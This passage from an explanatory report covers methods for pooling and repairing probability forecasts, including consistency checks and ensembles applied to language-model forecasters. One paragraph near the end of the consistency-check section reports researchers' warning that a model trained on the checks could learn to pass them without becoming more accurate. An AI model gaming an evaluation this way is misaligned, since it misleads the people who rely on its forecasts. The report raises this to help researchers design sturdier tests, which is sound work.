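Forecasters soon applied the factor to log odds, although the theorem covers only averages of estimated quantities and squared error. For event A, with a base rate of 0.5, the three-expert factor of 1.42 lowers the estimate from 0.186 to 0.11, and √3 lowers it to 0.07. But if 5% of comparable systems have an incident each year and the organisation uses that as the base rate, the factor of 1.42 raises the estimate to 0.30. The choice of base rate therefore determines whether extremizing raises or lowers the estimate, and whether the organisation should buy its $250,000 safeguard.

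The adapted formula did well on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Most Metaculus questions had dozens of forecasters, so the factor was usually close to 1.7. All the pools in this table gave more weight to recent forecasts. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 for every question | 0.230 | 0.652 |
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 |
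| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Logarithmic pool, factor of 1.55 fitted to these questions | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Adapted formula, base rate 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Adapted formula, base rate 0.36 | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The theoretical factor did about as well as the one chosen after the outcomes were known, which partly addresses the concern about fitting a factor in hindsight. The best result used a base rate of 0.36, the proportion of these same questions that resolved "yes". Nobody could have known that exact proportion in advance, although it had been fairly stable over time.

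Critics replied that the gain came from a crowd that had since changed. By one measure, Metaculus forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% underconfident afterwards. Unless past forecasts were perfectly calibrated, some adjustment will always improve them in hindsight, so the improvement does not show that future forecasts need adjusting. The size of the adjustment also matters, since on a similar set of 847 questions a factor of 2.5 worsened the logarithmic pool's logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386.

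Defenders expected a crowd's confidence to change slowly and proposed fitting the factor to the last 100 resolved questions. When a critic tried this on about 200 recent questions, the fitted version did only very slightly better than the ordinary logarithmic pool and the median, too little to settle the argument. The critic also pointed out that forecasters who can see one another's forecasts are less independent, so there is less reason to extremize on a public platform than on a panel whose members answer separately.

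Extremizing a pool that is already calibrated makes it overconfident. Suppose events with a pooled probability of 0.186 happen 18.6% of the time. Moving the forecast to 0.11 adds about 0.006 to the expected Brier score. It would also lead the organisation to reject a $150,000 safeguard whose expected benefit is $186,000. Overconfidence can also arise when an organisation fits an extremizing factor to one version of a language model and keeps it for the next, which may be better calibrated or may err in the other direction.

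### Extremizing can undo a repair

The formula treats each event separately, so it can make coherent forecasts incoherent. The probabilities of A and not-A still sum to 1, because their log odds are equal in size and opposite in sign. But suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, with pooled probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a factor of 2, they become 0.500, 0.155 and 0.059, which sum to 0.714.

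Squaring the three probabilities and dividing each square by the sum of the squares instead gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, which are coherent apart from rounding. This method requires a probability for every outcome. If a panel has answered only some overlapping questions, its probabilities need another repair after extremizing, which may reverse part of the change.

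## Pooling and repair as one minimisation, 2017 to 2024

Disagreement is a special case of incoherence, so repair can remove it. The example panel's three estimates of event A are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and a coherent set must give the same number for all three. Finding the nearest coherent set therefore means replacing three numbers with one, which is what an opinion pool does. Pooling is thus a special case of repair, and the distance used for the repair determines which pool results.

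Under squared distance, the common value *p* minimises (*p* − 0.10)² + (*p* − 0.20)² + (*p* − 0.30)². The minimum is at the mean, 0.20, so squared distance gives the linear pool.

### The Kullback-Leibler divergence and its transpose

The main alternative to squared distance comes from information theory. If an evaluator states a probability *q* and the repair would replace it with *p*, the binary Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

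*f*(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The divergence *f*(*p*, *q*) is 0 when *p* and *q* are equal and positive otherwise, but it is not symmetric. It is 1.61 for raising a stated 0.01 to 0.50 and 0.64 for lowering a stated 0.50 to 0.01. The transposed divergence, *f*(*q*, *p*), swaps these two values.

Hess and Levine show that minimising the KL divergence, summed over the evaluators, gives the logarithmic pool, and that minimising its transpose gives the linear pool. The derivative of *f*(*p*, *q*) with respect to *p* is the log odds of *p* minus the log odds of *q*. These differences sum to zero at the minimum, so the log odds of *p* must be the mean of the evaluators' log odds. For A, this gives the logarithmic pool, 0.186. The derivative of the transposed divergence is (*p* − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)). The denominator is the same for every evaluator, so the sum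 is zero when *p* is the mean of the stated probabilities, which is 0.20 for A. Abbas (2009), in *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools*, had already obtained the two pools from the two directions of the divergence.

The KL divergence also explains the logarithmic pool's veto, because if an evaluator answers 0, the divergence is infinite for every *p* above 0. The transposed divergence for an answer of 0 is −ln(1 − *p*), which is finite for any *p* below 1, so no evaluator has a veto.

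Repairing the probabilities of an event and its negation is also a form of pooling. An answer of 0.70 for not-A amounts to a second estimate of 0.30 for A. If the direct answer for A is 0.20, minimising squared distance or the transposed divergence gives the average, 0.25, and minimising the KL divergence gives the logarithmic pool, 0.247.

### Three exclusive events

The choice of distance can matter much more than this. In one of Hess and Levine's examples, exactly one of three events must happen, but the estimates are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.99, which sum to 1.69.

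At the minimum, moving a little probability from one event to another cannot reduce the total distance. Under the KL divergence, the log odds of every event therefore shift by the same amount, here −2.54. The log odds of the third event fall from 4.60 to 2.05, so its probability is still high.

Minimising squared distance instead subtracts the same amount from each probability, unless that would make one negative. Subtracting 0.23 from all three would make the first negative, so the first becomes 0 and the other two each fall by 0.295.

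| | Stated | KL divergence | Transposed divergence | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First event | 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.042 | 0 |
| Second event | 0.60 | 0.105 | 0.295 | 0.305 |
| Third event | 0.99 | 0.886 | 0.663 | 0.695 |

The second event is almost three times as likely under squared distance as under the KL divergence. An estimate of 0.99 is far from 0.5 in log odds, and the KL divergence heavily penalises moving it toward the middle. That is reasonable if the evaluator knows something decisive about the third event, but if the evaluator is merely overconfident, the repair takes probability from the other two events for no good reason.

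### Which distance to use

One way to choose the distance is to match it to the score that will be used to judge the forecasts. Predd and colleagues proved that repair with the matching distance improves the total score whatever happens. This distance is the expected extra penalty for reporting *q* when the true probability is *p*. For the logarithmic score, it is the KL divergence.

In the three-event example, repair by KL divergence improves the total logarithmic score by 0.79 whichever event happens. Repair by the transposed divergence improves it by 3.21 if the first event happens, 2.87 if the second does and 0.23 if the third does, so the guaranteed improvement is only 0.23. Repair by squared distance makes the score infinitely bad if the first event happens.

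No other coherent set guarantees more than 0.79, but a guarantee describes only the worst case. The transposed divergence does worse than the KL divergence only when the event assigned a probability of 0.99 happens. Someone who doubts that estimate could sensibly prefer the transposed divergence, even under the logarithmic score.

A different argument supports the transposed divergence when evaluators report frequencies they have observed. Suppose evaluator *i* sees *w*ᵢ independent trials of an event and reports the fraction in which it happened. Hess and Levine prove that minimising the sum of *w*ᵢ*f*(*q*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) gives the coherent probabilities under which these reports were most likely. For a single event, the result is the total number of occurrences divided by the total number of trials. If one evaluator knows of 20 comparable systems, 2 of which had incidents, and another knows of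 100, 30 of which did, the result is 32/120 = 0.267.

The argument assumes that the trials are separate. If ten runs of a model all report 0.10 because they rely on the same 20 systems, the formula counts those systems ten times and the answer falls to 50/300 = 0.167. A language model's probability is also rarely an observed frequency, so for most AI panels the intended score is a better guide to choosing the distance.

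The KL divergence also gives more weight to contradictions that involve small probabilities. The pairs (0.20, 0.70) and (0.02, 0.88) each sum to 0.90 instead of 1. Each has a squared distance of 0.005 from the nearest coherent pair, but the KL divergence is 0.013 for the first and 0.045 for the second. An organisation that weights evaluators by coherence could use KL divergence to reduce the advantage that squared distance gives to low estimates.

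Hess and Levine also compared the two divergences on a task with known answers, guessing a hidden letter in a word. One evaluator used the two letters before the gap and the other used the two after it. Both relied on letter frequencies in a list of 10,000 common words. On the five-letter words, the combined forecast gave the hidden letter the highest probability about 34% of the time with the KL divergence and 33% with its transpose. The score depends only on which letter had the highest probability, so it would not reflect most differences in the probabilities themselves.

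### Repair first or pool first

An organisation can repair each evaluator's row and then pool the results, or pool first and then repair. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) works out when the order matters. In the paper's example, two epidemiologists estimate the chance that the next flu pandemic will come in a particular year. Amira gives 0.5 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", and Benito gives 0.2 and 0.6.

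Pettigrew considers squared distance and a generalised KL divergence, the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) − *p* + *q* over the listed events. Unlike the binary version, this divergence has no separate term for an event failing to happen. When exactly one of the events must happen, repairing the estimates with it multiplies them all by the same factor so that they sum to 1. Amira's estimates become 0.83 and 0.17, whereas squared distance gives 0.70 and 0.30.

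With a weight of 0.4 on Amira and 0.6 on Benito, the probability of "yes" is:

| Repair | Pool | Repair first | Pool first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | Linear | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Generalised KL | Logarithmic | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Generalised KL | Linear | 0.483 | 0.444 |
| Squared distance | Logarithmic | 0.458 | 0.496 |

The logarithmic pool here is the version for several outcomes, which rescales its results to sum to 1. In the two matched pairs, pooling and then repairing gives the same answer as repairing and then pooling, and so does doing both in a single minimisation. Pettigrew proves that, among Bregman divergences, all three procedures agree for the linear pool only under squared distance, and for the logarithmic pool only under the generalised KL divergence.

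Pettigrew wants agreement because someone with two different answers and no reason to prefer either cannot justify acting on one of them. But there may be such a reason, depending on why the estimates are incoherent. Pettigrew considers people who never thought about how the events were related, and finds no convincing reason to pool first in that case.

The match between squared distance and the linear pool is exact for an event and its negation, but it can fail on longer lists. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen. One evaluator gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Repairing the first row gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and averaging the rows then gives the third event 0.30. Averaging first and then repairing gives it 0.20. The results differ because a probability cannot go below 0, and this limit affects the repair of the first evaluator's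 row but not the repair of the average. The same effect is much smaller in the example panel, where repairing each row and then averaging gives 0.261 for A and 0.258 for B, while averaging first gives 0.26 for both.

Sampling noise is a reason to pool repeated runs of one model before repairing them. If two runs both give A 0.20, while one gives B 0.10 and the other gives B 0.26, the averages are 0.20 for A and 0.18 for B, which are coherent and need no repair. Repairing each run first changes the second run to 0.23 for both events, so the averages become 0.215 for A and 0.165 for B. Noise that averaging would have cancelled now pushes the two estimates apart. More runs would not remove this bias, because repair changes only the runs in which B exceeds A.

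### The choice of questions

All these repairs depend on which questions the organisation asks and how often. If a single evaluator gives 0.20 for A and 0.70 for not-A, the squared-distance repair gives 0.25 for A. If the organisation asks about not-A twice and gets the same answer, the repair averages 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30, and A rises to 0.267. Asking about A twice instead lowers it to 0.233. The organisation's $250,000 safeguard against a $1 million loss is worth buying at 0.267 but not at 0.233, although the evaluator has given no new information. Adding a different question also changes the result, and including the panel's 0.28 for B makes the repaired probability of A 0.26.

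The linear pool avoids this problem if every evaluator is coherent and answers every question, since the averages are then coherent and need no repair. With the generalised KL divergence, the problem remains even in this case. In another of Pettigrew's examples, two coherent experts estimate whether the next pandemic will come in 2019, in 2020 or in neither year. One gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the other gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool for "neither" is 0.257. Adding the question "2019 or 2020?" to the minimisation raises it to 0.272, even though the experts' answers to that question follow from their other answers. Pettigrew counts this against the generalised KL divergence and the logarithmic pool.

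Weights can correct for repeated questions, but weighting by the number of answers is wrong if their errors are correlated. Suppose the organisation asks about A once and about not-A ten times, and again gets 0.20 and an average of 0.70. Weighting by the number of answers gives A a probability of 0.291. Now suppose each answer contains sampling noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, plus another error with the same standard deviation that recurs whenever the model gets the same question. Averaging ten answers then reduces the error variance only from 0.020 to 0.011. If the recurring errors for the two questions are independent, weighting each average by one divided by its variance gives 0.265. To use these weights, the organisation would need to estimate how much of the error recurs, and it cannot do that from variation between runs.

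Hess and Levine address the related problem that evaluators can gain influence by answering more questions. Dividing each evaluator's total distance by their number of answers gives everyone equal weight, but the result still depends on which of their probabilities they stated. Hess and Levine therefore require content invariance, which means the result must not change when an evaluator states a probability that already follows from their other answers.

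Their remedy is to fill in the implied probabilities first, as Pettigrew does for skipped questions. In their example, exactly one of four outcomes must happen. One evaluator gives 0.5 to "first or second" and 0.9 to "one of the first three". Another gives 0.3 to "first or second", 0.2 to "second or third" and 0.6 to "fourth". Using the KL divergence with only the stated answers gives "second or third" a probability of 0.25. But the first evaluator's answers imply a probability of 0.4 for the third outcome alone. Including everything that follows from the answers raises "second or third" to 0.46.

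The remedy again works only for coherent evaluators. An organisation could repair each row first, but the order of repair and pooling would matter again. The number of implied probabilities can also double with each additional answer, so Hess and Levine offer a version that uses a smaller set of events. This version gives 0.42 in the same example.

Balancing the questions does not correct for copies, such as the ten runs in the earlier panel with one person, because equal weight per evaluator still favours the runs. With a record of outcomes, an organisation could learn better weights. Neyman and Roughgarden show that when the pooling method matches a bounded proper score, as the linear pool matches the Brier score, a simple procedure can adjust the weights after each outcome. Over *T* questions, the amount by which its average score trails that of the best fixed weights shrinks in proportion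 to 1/√*T*. Because the procedure adjusts the weights using the accuracy of the whole pool, it accounts for errors that evaluators share, which weights based on separate track records would not.

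## Testing language models for contradictory probabilities, 2023 to 2026

An organisation cannot learn weights from outcomes until questions are resolved, and many questions about AI risk will stay open for years. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed a test that does not need outcomes. If several questions are logically related, their true answers must satisfy that relation, so a model whose answers violate it is wrong on at least one of the questions, even if nobody knows which.

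They first applied this to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human, and found that its evaluations still contradicted each other. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board cannot change who is winning. But in 6.1% of 200,000 such positions, doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.1 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

They then gave forecasting questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Besides negation, they checked whether rewording a question changed the answer and whether forecasts for successive years moved in a possible direction (the world record time for the 100 metres, for example, cannot rise). They also checked whether the forecasts obeyed Bayes' rule, which requires P(X given Y) × P(Y) to equal P(Y given X) × P(X). The table gives the share of tests in which the violation exceeded 0.2 on a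 scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, they prompted GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the negation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Successive years | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The rows are not comparable with one another. For Bayes' rule, the measure is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 counts as a violation of 0.2. For negation, the sum of the two probabilities must differ from 1 by 0.2 to count as a violation of the same size.

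When Fluri and colleagues asked exactly the same question four times, random variation accounted for less than 20% of the large violations they had found by rewording. Averaging repeated runs would therefore have left most of these contradictions in place. The negation prompt fixed the problem it was written for but did not make GPT-4 more consistent on the other checks.

### A pull toward 0.5

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for a pattern in the contradictions. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 on 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. For each pair, they asked separately about the single events and about combinations such as "X and Y". They then put the answers into eight expressions that equal 0 for any coherent forecaster. Two of them are

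P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y) − P(X or Y)

P(X) + P(Y and not X) − P(X or Y)

The first expression adds two probabilities and subtracts two, while the second adds two and subtracts one. In people, expressions of the first kind average about 0. Expressions with more added than subtracted terms average above 0, and the average is about twice as large when there are two extra added terms as when there is one. All four models showed the same general pattern. The deviations were smaller in the larger models, but none was perfectly coherent.

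Zhu and Griffiths explain this with the Bayesian sampler, a model of human judgement. Suppose someone estimates a probability by imagining *N* cases and counting those in which the event happens. Before answering, they mix in prior expectations, which work like β extra cases in which the event happens and β in which it does not. If the underlying probability is θ, the average answer is

(*N*θ + β)/(*N* + 2β)

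With *N* = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1, so every answer moves a fifth of the way toward 0.5. Suppose X is an incident in the first half of the year, with an underlying probability of 0.20, and Y is an incident in the second half. The underlying probability is 0.30 for an incident only in the second half and 0.50 for an incident at any time in the year. The average answers are then 0.26, 0.34 and 0.50. The first two sum to 0.60, so the second expression equals 0.10 instead of 0. Each added term contributes an extra 0.10 and each subtracted term removes 0.10, so only the surplus of added terms over subtracted terms matters. If the forecaster imagines no cases at all, every answer is 0.5, and the deviation reaches 0.5 for a surplus of one and 1 for a surplus of two.

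The sampler also predicts how much repeated answers vary. The variance is *N*θ(1 − θ)/(*N* + 2β)², which is largest at θ = 0.5 and falls toward 0 at both ends. Zhu and Griffiths asked the models each question five times and found this inverted-U pattern in their answers. Psychologists had already found the same pattern in people's answers.

If the explanation is right, averaging a panel of runs would reduce the variation between runs but not the pull toward 0.5, because every run has the same prior. The negation check would not detect the pull either. In the example, the average answers for an event and its negation are 0.8θ + 0.1 and 0.8(1 − θ) + 0.1, which always sum to 1.

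Zhu and Griffiths's explanation is a conjecture. They argue that a model trained to predict the next word implicitly does Bayesian inference about whatever produced the text. The argument depends on an assumption about word order that they admit may not hold for individual words. A rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the imagined cases, fits the models' answers about equally well.

### Later models

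By 2025, one of the simplest contradictions, giving two opposing outcomes probabilities that don't sum to 1, had almost disappeared from at least one model under favourable conditions. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 the questions from an experiment in which people had estimated the chances that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win various states in 2020. They did this 553 times, each time including the age, gender, education and home state of one participant. The sum of the two candidates' chances of winning a state differed from 1 by an average of 0.248 for people and 0.00004 for GPT-5.

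But GPT-5 had access to its last seven answers. The six questions about single states came first, so it had all its earlier answers available as it worked through them. Separate runs lack this help, and Filbry and colleagues found many more violations in separate chats than within one conversation. Even with its recent answers available, GPT-5 gave a combination of two results a higher probability than one of its parts in 18.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% for people.

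Tests that ask about a statement and its negation in separate requests still find contradictory probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used 160 short texts, each of which fits exactly one of three labels. It compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model run with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The sum of Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 1 by an average of 0.064, about five times what its variation between repeats would produce. For Qwen, the average difference was 0.122 when the model wrote out its probabilities and 0.293 when the researchers calculated them from how likely "yes" and "no" were as its next word. An organisation that reads probabilities directly from a model's next-word predictions may therefore measure much more incoherence than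 one that asks for a number.

Jev also gave single labels an average probability of 0.38, so the three probabilities for each text summed to about 1.14. A pull toward 0.5 would raise this average above 1/3, but it would also lower the average for "not X" below 2/3, and that average was about 0.67. The Bayesian sampler therefore does not fully describe Jev's errors.

Contradictions are more common in questions that take several steps. Potash found that when seven models from 2026 assigned probabilities to mutually exclusive possibilities, the probabilities nearly always summed to about 1. The models contradicted themselves more often when they had to infer something unstated, such as whether a news source was careful, and use it to judge a claim. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer and the one calculated from the parts differed by less than two percentage points on average.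 On the hardest group of questions, Claude Haiku 5.5's two answers differed by 0.80 in log odds, equivalent to the difference between probabilities of 0.50 and 0.69.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate contradictions that change with the wording from those that persist. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log odds. The persistent part was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini, but both figures are uncertain because they come from only 83 cases. If the difference is real, averaging over wordings would repair much of GLM's incoherence but little of Gemini's.

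Context can also create contradictions. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model ranged from $0.002 to $0.199 per dollar staked. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model, but telling it the company's name made its answers less coherent, and adding a news headline made them even less so. Evaluators on a risk panel usually get a lot of background material, so their coherence on bare questions may be a poor predictor of their coherence with that material.

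### Ten checks on one scale

Fluri and colleagues had used a different measure for each check, so nobody could add up the violations. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) put ten checks on a common scale and compared the results with forecasting accuracy.

The researchers began with 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions had known answers but concerned events after the tested models' training data ended. GPT-4o then turned these questions into related sets. For example, it combined "Will X happen?" and "Will Y happen?" into "Will both happen?" and "Will at least one happen?". A model scored 2,000 candidate pairs for relevance, and the researchers kept the 200 best for each check. Another model call rejected sets that lacked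 the intended logical structure. The forecaster then answered every question separately.

Violations are measured on a common scale, as the largest total profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happens. Each forecast is treated as the opening price in a market run by an automatic dealer. A trader who moves the price of an event from *q* to *p* earns ln(*p*/*q*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) if it does not. The largest guaranteed profit is also the largest guaranteed improvement in the total logarithmic score from replacing the forecasts with coherent ones.

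Take the example panel's averages of 0.20 for A and 0.70 for not-A. The trader moves the price of A to *p* and that of not-A to 1 − *p*. The total profit is

- 2 ln *p* − ln(0.20 × 0.30) if A happens
- 2 ln(1 − *p*) − ln(0.80 × 0.70) if A does not happen

Raising *p* increases the profit in one case and reduces it in the other, so the guaranteed profit is largest when the two are equal. This requires

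2 ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ln(0.06/0.56) = −2.234

The log odds of *p* are therefore −1.117, so *p* is 0.247. Substituting this into either line gives a profit of about 0.0135. This price is the logarithmic pool of 0.20 and 0.30, the same result as repair by KL divergence.

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the violation is at least 0.01, which is roughly the violation produced by giving an event a probability of 0.50 and its negation 0.60. The panel's averages fail by this standard. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed each check on the platform questions, and the correlation between average violation and Brier score across the forecasters tested. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

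| Check | Required relation | o1-mini failures | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(X) + P(not X) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(X) = P(X reworded) | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(X) ≤ P(Y) if X implies Y | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(X) + P(Y) = P(X or Y) + P(X and Y) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(X and Y) at most the smaller of P(X) and P(Y), at least P(X) + P(Y) − 1 | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
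| Or | P(X or Y) at least the larger of P(X) and P(Y), at most their sum | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y and not X) | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(X) × P(Y given X) × P(Z given X and Y) = P(X and Y and Z) | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(X) = P(X given Y) × P(Y) + P(X given not Y) × P(not Y) | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
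| All ten | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two checks that multiply conditional probabilities correlated best with accuracy on both sets of questions. Negation, the easiest check to run, had a correlation of 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. An organisation that wants to compare models before outcomes are known should therefore include conditional questions.

These correlations come from at most 15 forecasters, and the researchers left out any that did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5. Some models may be both more consistent and more accurate simply because they are better at most things. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks together. The same explanation may apply to the rank correlation of 0.91 that Andrews and Sarkar found across their 15 models.

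### Using the checks to repair forecasts

The prices that give the trader the largest guaranteed profit are also repaired forecasts. Paleka and colleagues used this idea to build ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, the system generates the related questions needed for a check, collects the underlying model's answers to all of them, and returns the repaired answer to the original question. In the negation check, if the model gives 0.20 for the question and 0.70 for its negation, the system returns 0.247.

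The repaired answers can still be inconsistent, because the system repairs each one using a different set of related questions. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system uses the second answer to repair the first, giving about 0.55, and the third to repair the second, giving about 0.65. The remedy is to apply the procedure to its own output several times.

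Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini on the news questions. In the table, lower is better in every column.

| Repair | Negation violation | Paraphrase violation | Conditional violation | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation, once | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.085 | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Negation, four times | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
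| Paraphrase, four times | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase, four times | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence, four times | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every repair reduced violations of the check it used, but did not reliably reduce violations of the others. Four rounds of negation repair cut negation violations by almost 90% but doubled violations of the conditional check. Accuracy improved with repairs based on paraphrases and expected evidence, and got worse whenever the repair included negation. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve forecasts.

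Repair is guaranteed to improve the total score for the question and its negation together, but ArbitrageForecaster returns only the answer to the original question, so accuracy on that question can fall even when the total score improves. If GPT-4o-mini was worse at negated questions than at the originals, this would explain the loss of accuracy. The gain from paraphrases probably arises because the repair averages the log odds of answers to differently worded questions, which removes some of the noise that wording introduces.

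Using all ten checks once takes 49 model calls per question, which Paleka and colleagues priced at about $0.02 with GPT-4o-mini. Each further round multiplies the number of calls by 49, so four rounds would take nearly 6 million calls and cost about $2,500 per question. They therefore tested only a few combinations of checks. An organisation that has already asked its panel a set of related questions can project the answers without any new calls. (A system from 2026 instead learns to reconcile conflicting forecasts.)

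### Forecasters that pass without knowing anything

A model that answers 0.5 to every question passes the negation check, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. It also passes six of the other nine checks. It fails only "but", where 0.5 should equal 0.5 + 0.5, and the two conditional checks, where 0.5 × 0.5 should equal 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 should equal 0.5. Ten runs of this model would give identical answers, and repairing the probabilities of an event and its negation would not change them. The Brier score would be 0.25 on every question. Evaluator 1 in the example panel fails the negation check with 0.10 for A and 0.80 for not-A, but if there is no incident, its Brier scores on the two questions are 0.01 and 0.04.

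The conditional checks rule out giving the same answer to every question, but a forecaster can still pass all ten checks without knowing anything about the events. It could treat every basic event as a separate coin flip, giving 0.5 to X, 0.25 to "X and Y", 0.75 to "X or Y" and 0.5 to "Y given X". Li and colleagues give a similar example for their three labels, where answering 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every negation passes all their tests.

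This matters most if developers train models to pass the checks. Paleka and colleagues warn that such a model could learn to satisfy them without becoming more accurate, as GPT-4o-mini's forecasts did after the negation repair. They suggest having a second model search for related questions on which the forecaster is likely to contradict itself. That would make the checks harder to pass by memorising a few rules, but a forecaster that treats everything as a coin flip would still pass them.

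## Pooling repeated forecasts from language models, 2024 to 2026

Consistency checks cannot measure how accurate a panel is, so researchers have also tested pooled AI forecasts on questions with known outcomes. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 language models with a tournament crowd of about 900 people on 31 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) and *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) summarise the result, reporting that the median of the models' forecasts was about as accurate as the human crowd. With so few questions, the test could have detected only a large difference in accuracy.

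The models' answers were also biased toward "yes". Pooling doesn't remove a bias that most of the models share, but asking about each event's negation can. Suppose the right probabilities for an event and its negation are 0.40 and 0.60, and the bias adds 0.08 to each answer. The answers are then 0.48 and 0.68, which sum to 1.16. Projection subtracts 0.08 from each, restoring 0.40 and 0.60.

### How pooled AI forecasts compare with expert forecasters

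ForecastBench is a public benchmark that releases 500 new questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half are about data series such as share prices. Its leaderboard uses the index 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. Higher scores are better, and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 50.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard of 20 April 2026. The superforecasters' median forecast led with 70.9 (a Brier score of about 0.085), followed by an ensemble from the company Cassi AI with 67.9 (about 0.103). Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.8 with a single answer and no searches, although its prompt included the crowd's forecast. It therefore came close to the best AI score without pooling.

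On market questions alone, the leading AI system, Cassi, had caught up with the superforecasters by May 2026. *The copier line*, an analysis of those questions, calculates that a forecaster who repeated the market price would score 70.93. The superforecasters score 4.67 points above that, and Cassi's entry of 10 May 2026 scores 5.67 points above it. But after a correction for testing 527 forecasters, none demonstrably beats the market price, so Cassi's one-point lead is weak evidence that it is better than the superforecasters.

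Metaculus compared pooled experts with AI more directly in four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025. A team of professional forecasters competed with a team of the best bots on questions whose outcomes nobody yet knew. The professionals won every contest, by 9 to 20 points per question, where 20 points means a logarithmic score about 0.20 better. They were still ahead of every individual bot in May 2026. If scores keep improving linearly at their past rate, AI would match expert forecasters in about November 2026 on ForecastBench and June 2027 on Metaculus.

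In a survey of 39 bot makers after Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, 86% of the prize winners said they combined several forecasts. Pooling is therefore standard practice among successful bots, but the survey doesn't show how much it helps.

### The AIA Forecaster

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, measured the effect of each stage of a system that they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It works as follows:

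1. Ten agents, each a separate run of OpenAI's o3 model, research the question independently. Each one chooses its own news searches, using earlier results to decide what to look for next, and gives a probability with its reasoning.
2. A supervisor agent reads the reasoning and looks for disagreements, for instance about how often similar events have happened.
3. The supervisor runs its own searches to settle these disagreements. It then proposes a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change. If its confidence is high, the new forecast replaces the mean of the ten. Otherwise the system keeps the mean.
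4. The system multiplies the log odds of the result by √3, about 1.73.

The table gives Brier scores on 498 ForecastBench questions, where lower is better.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| A model picks the best of ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| A model combines ten forecasts without new searches | 0.1168 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor with new searches | 0.1125 |
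| After recalibration | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.1110 |
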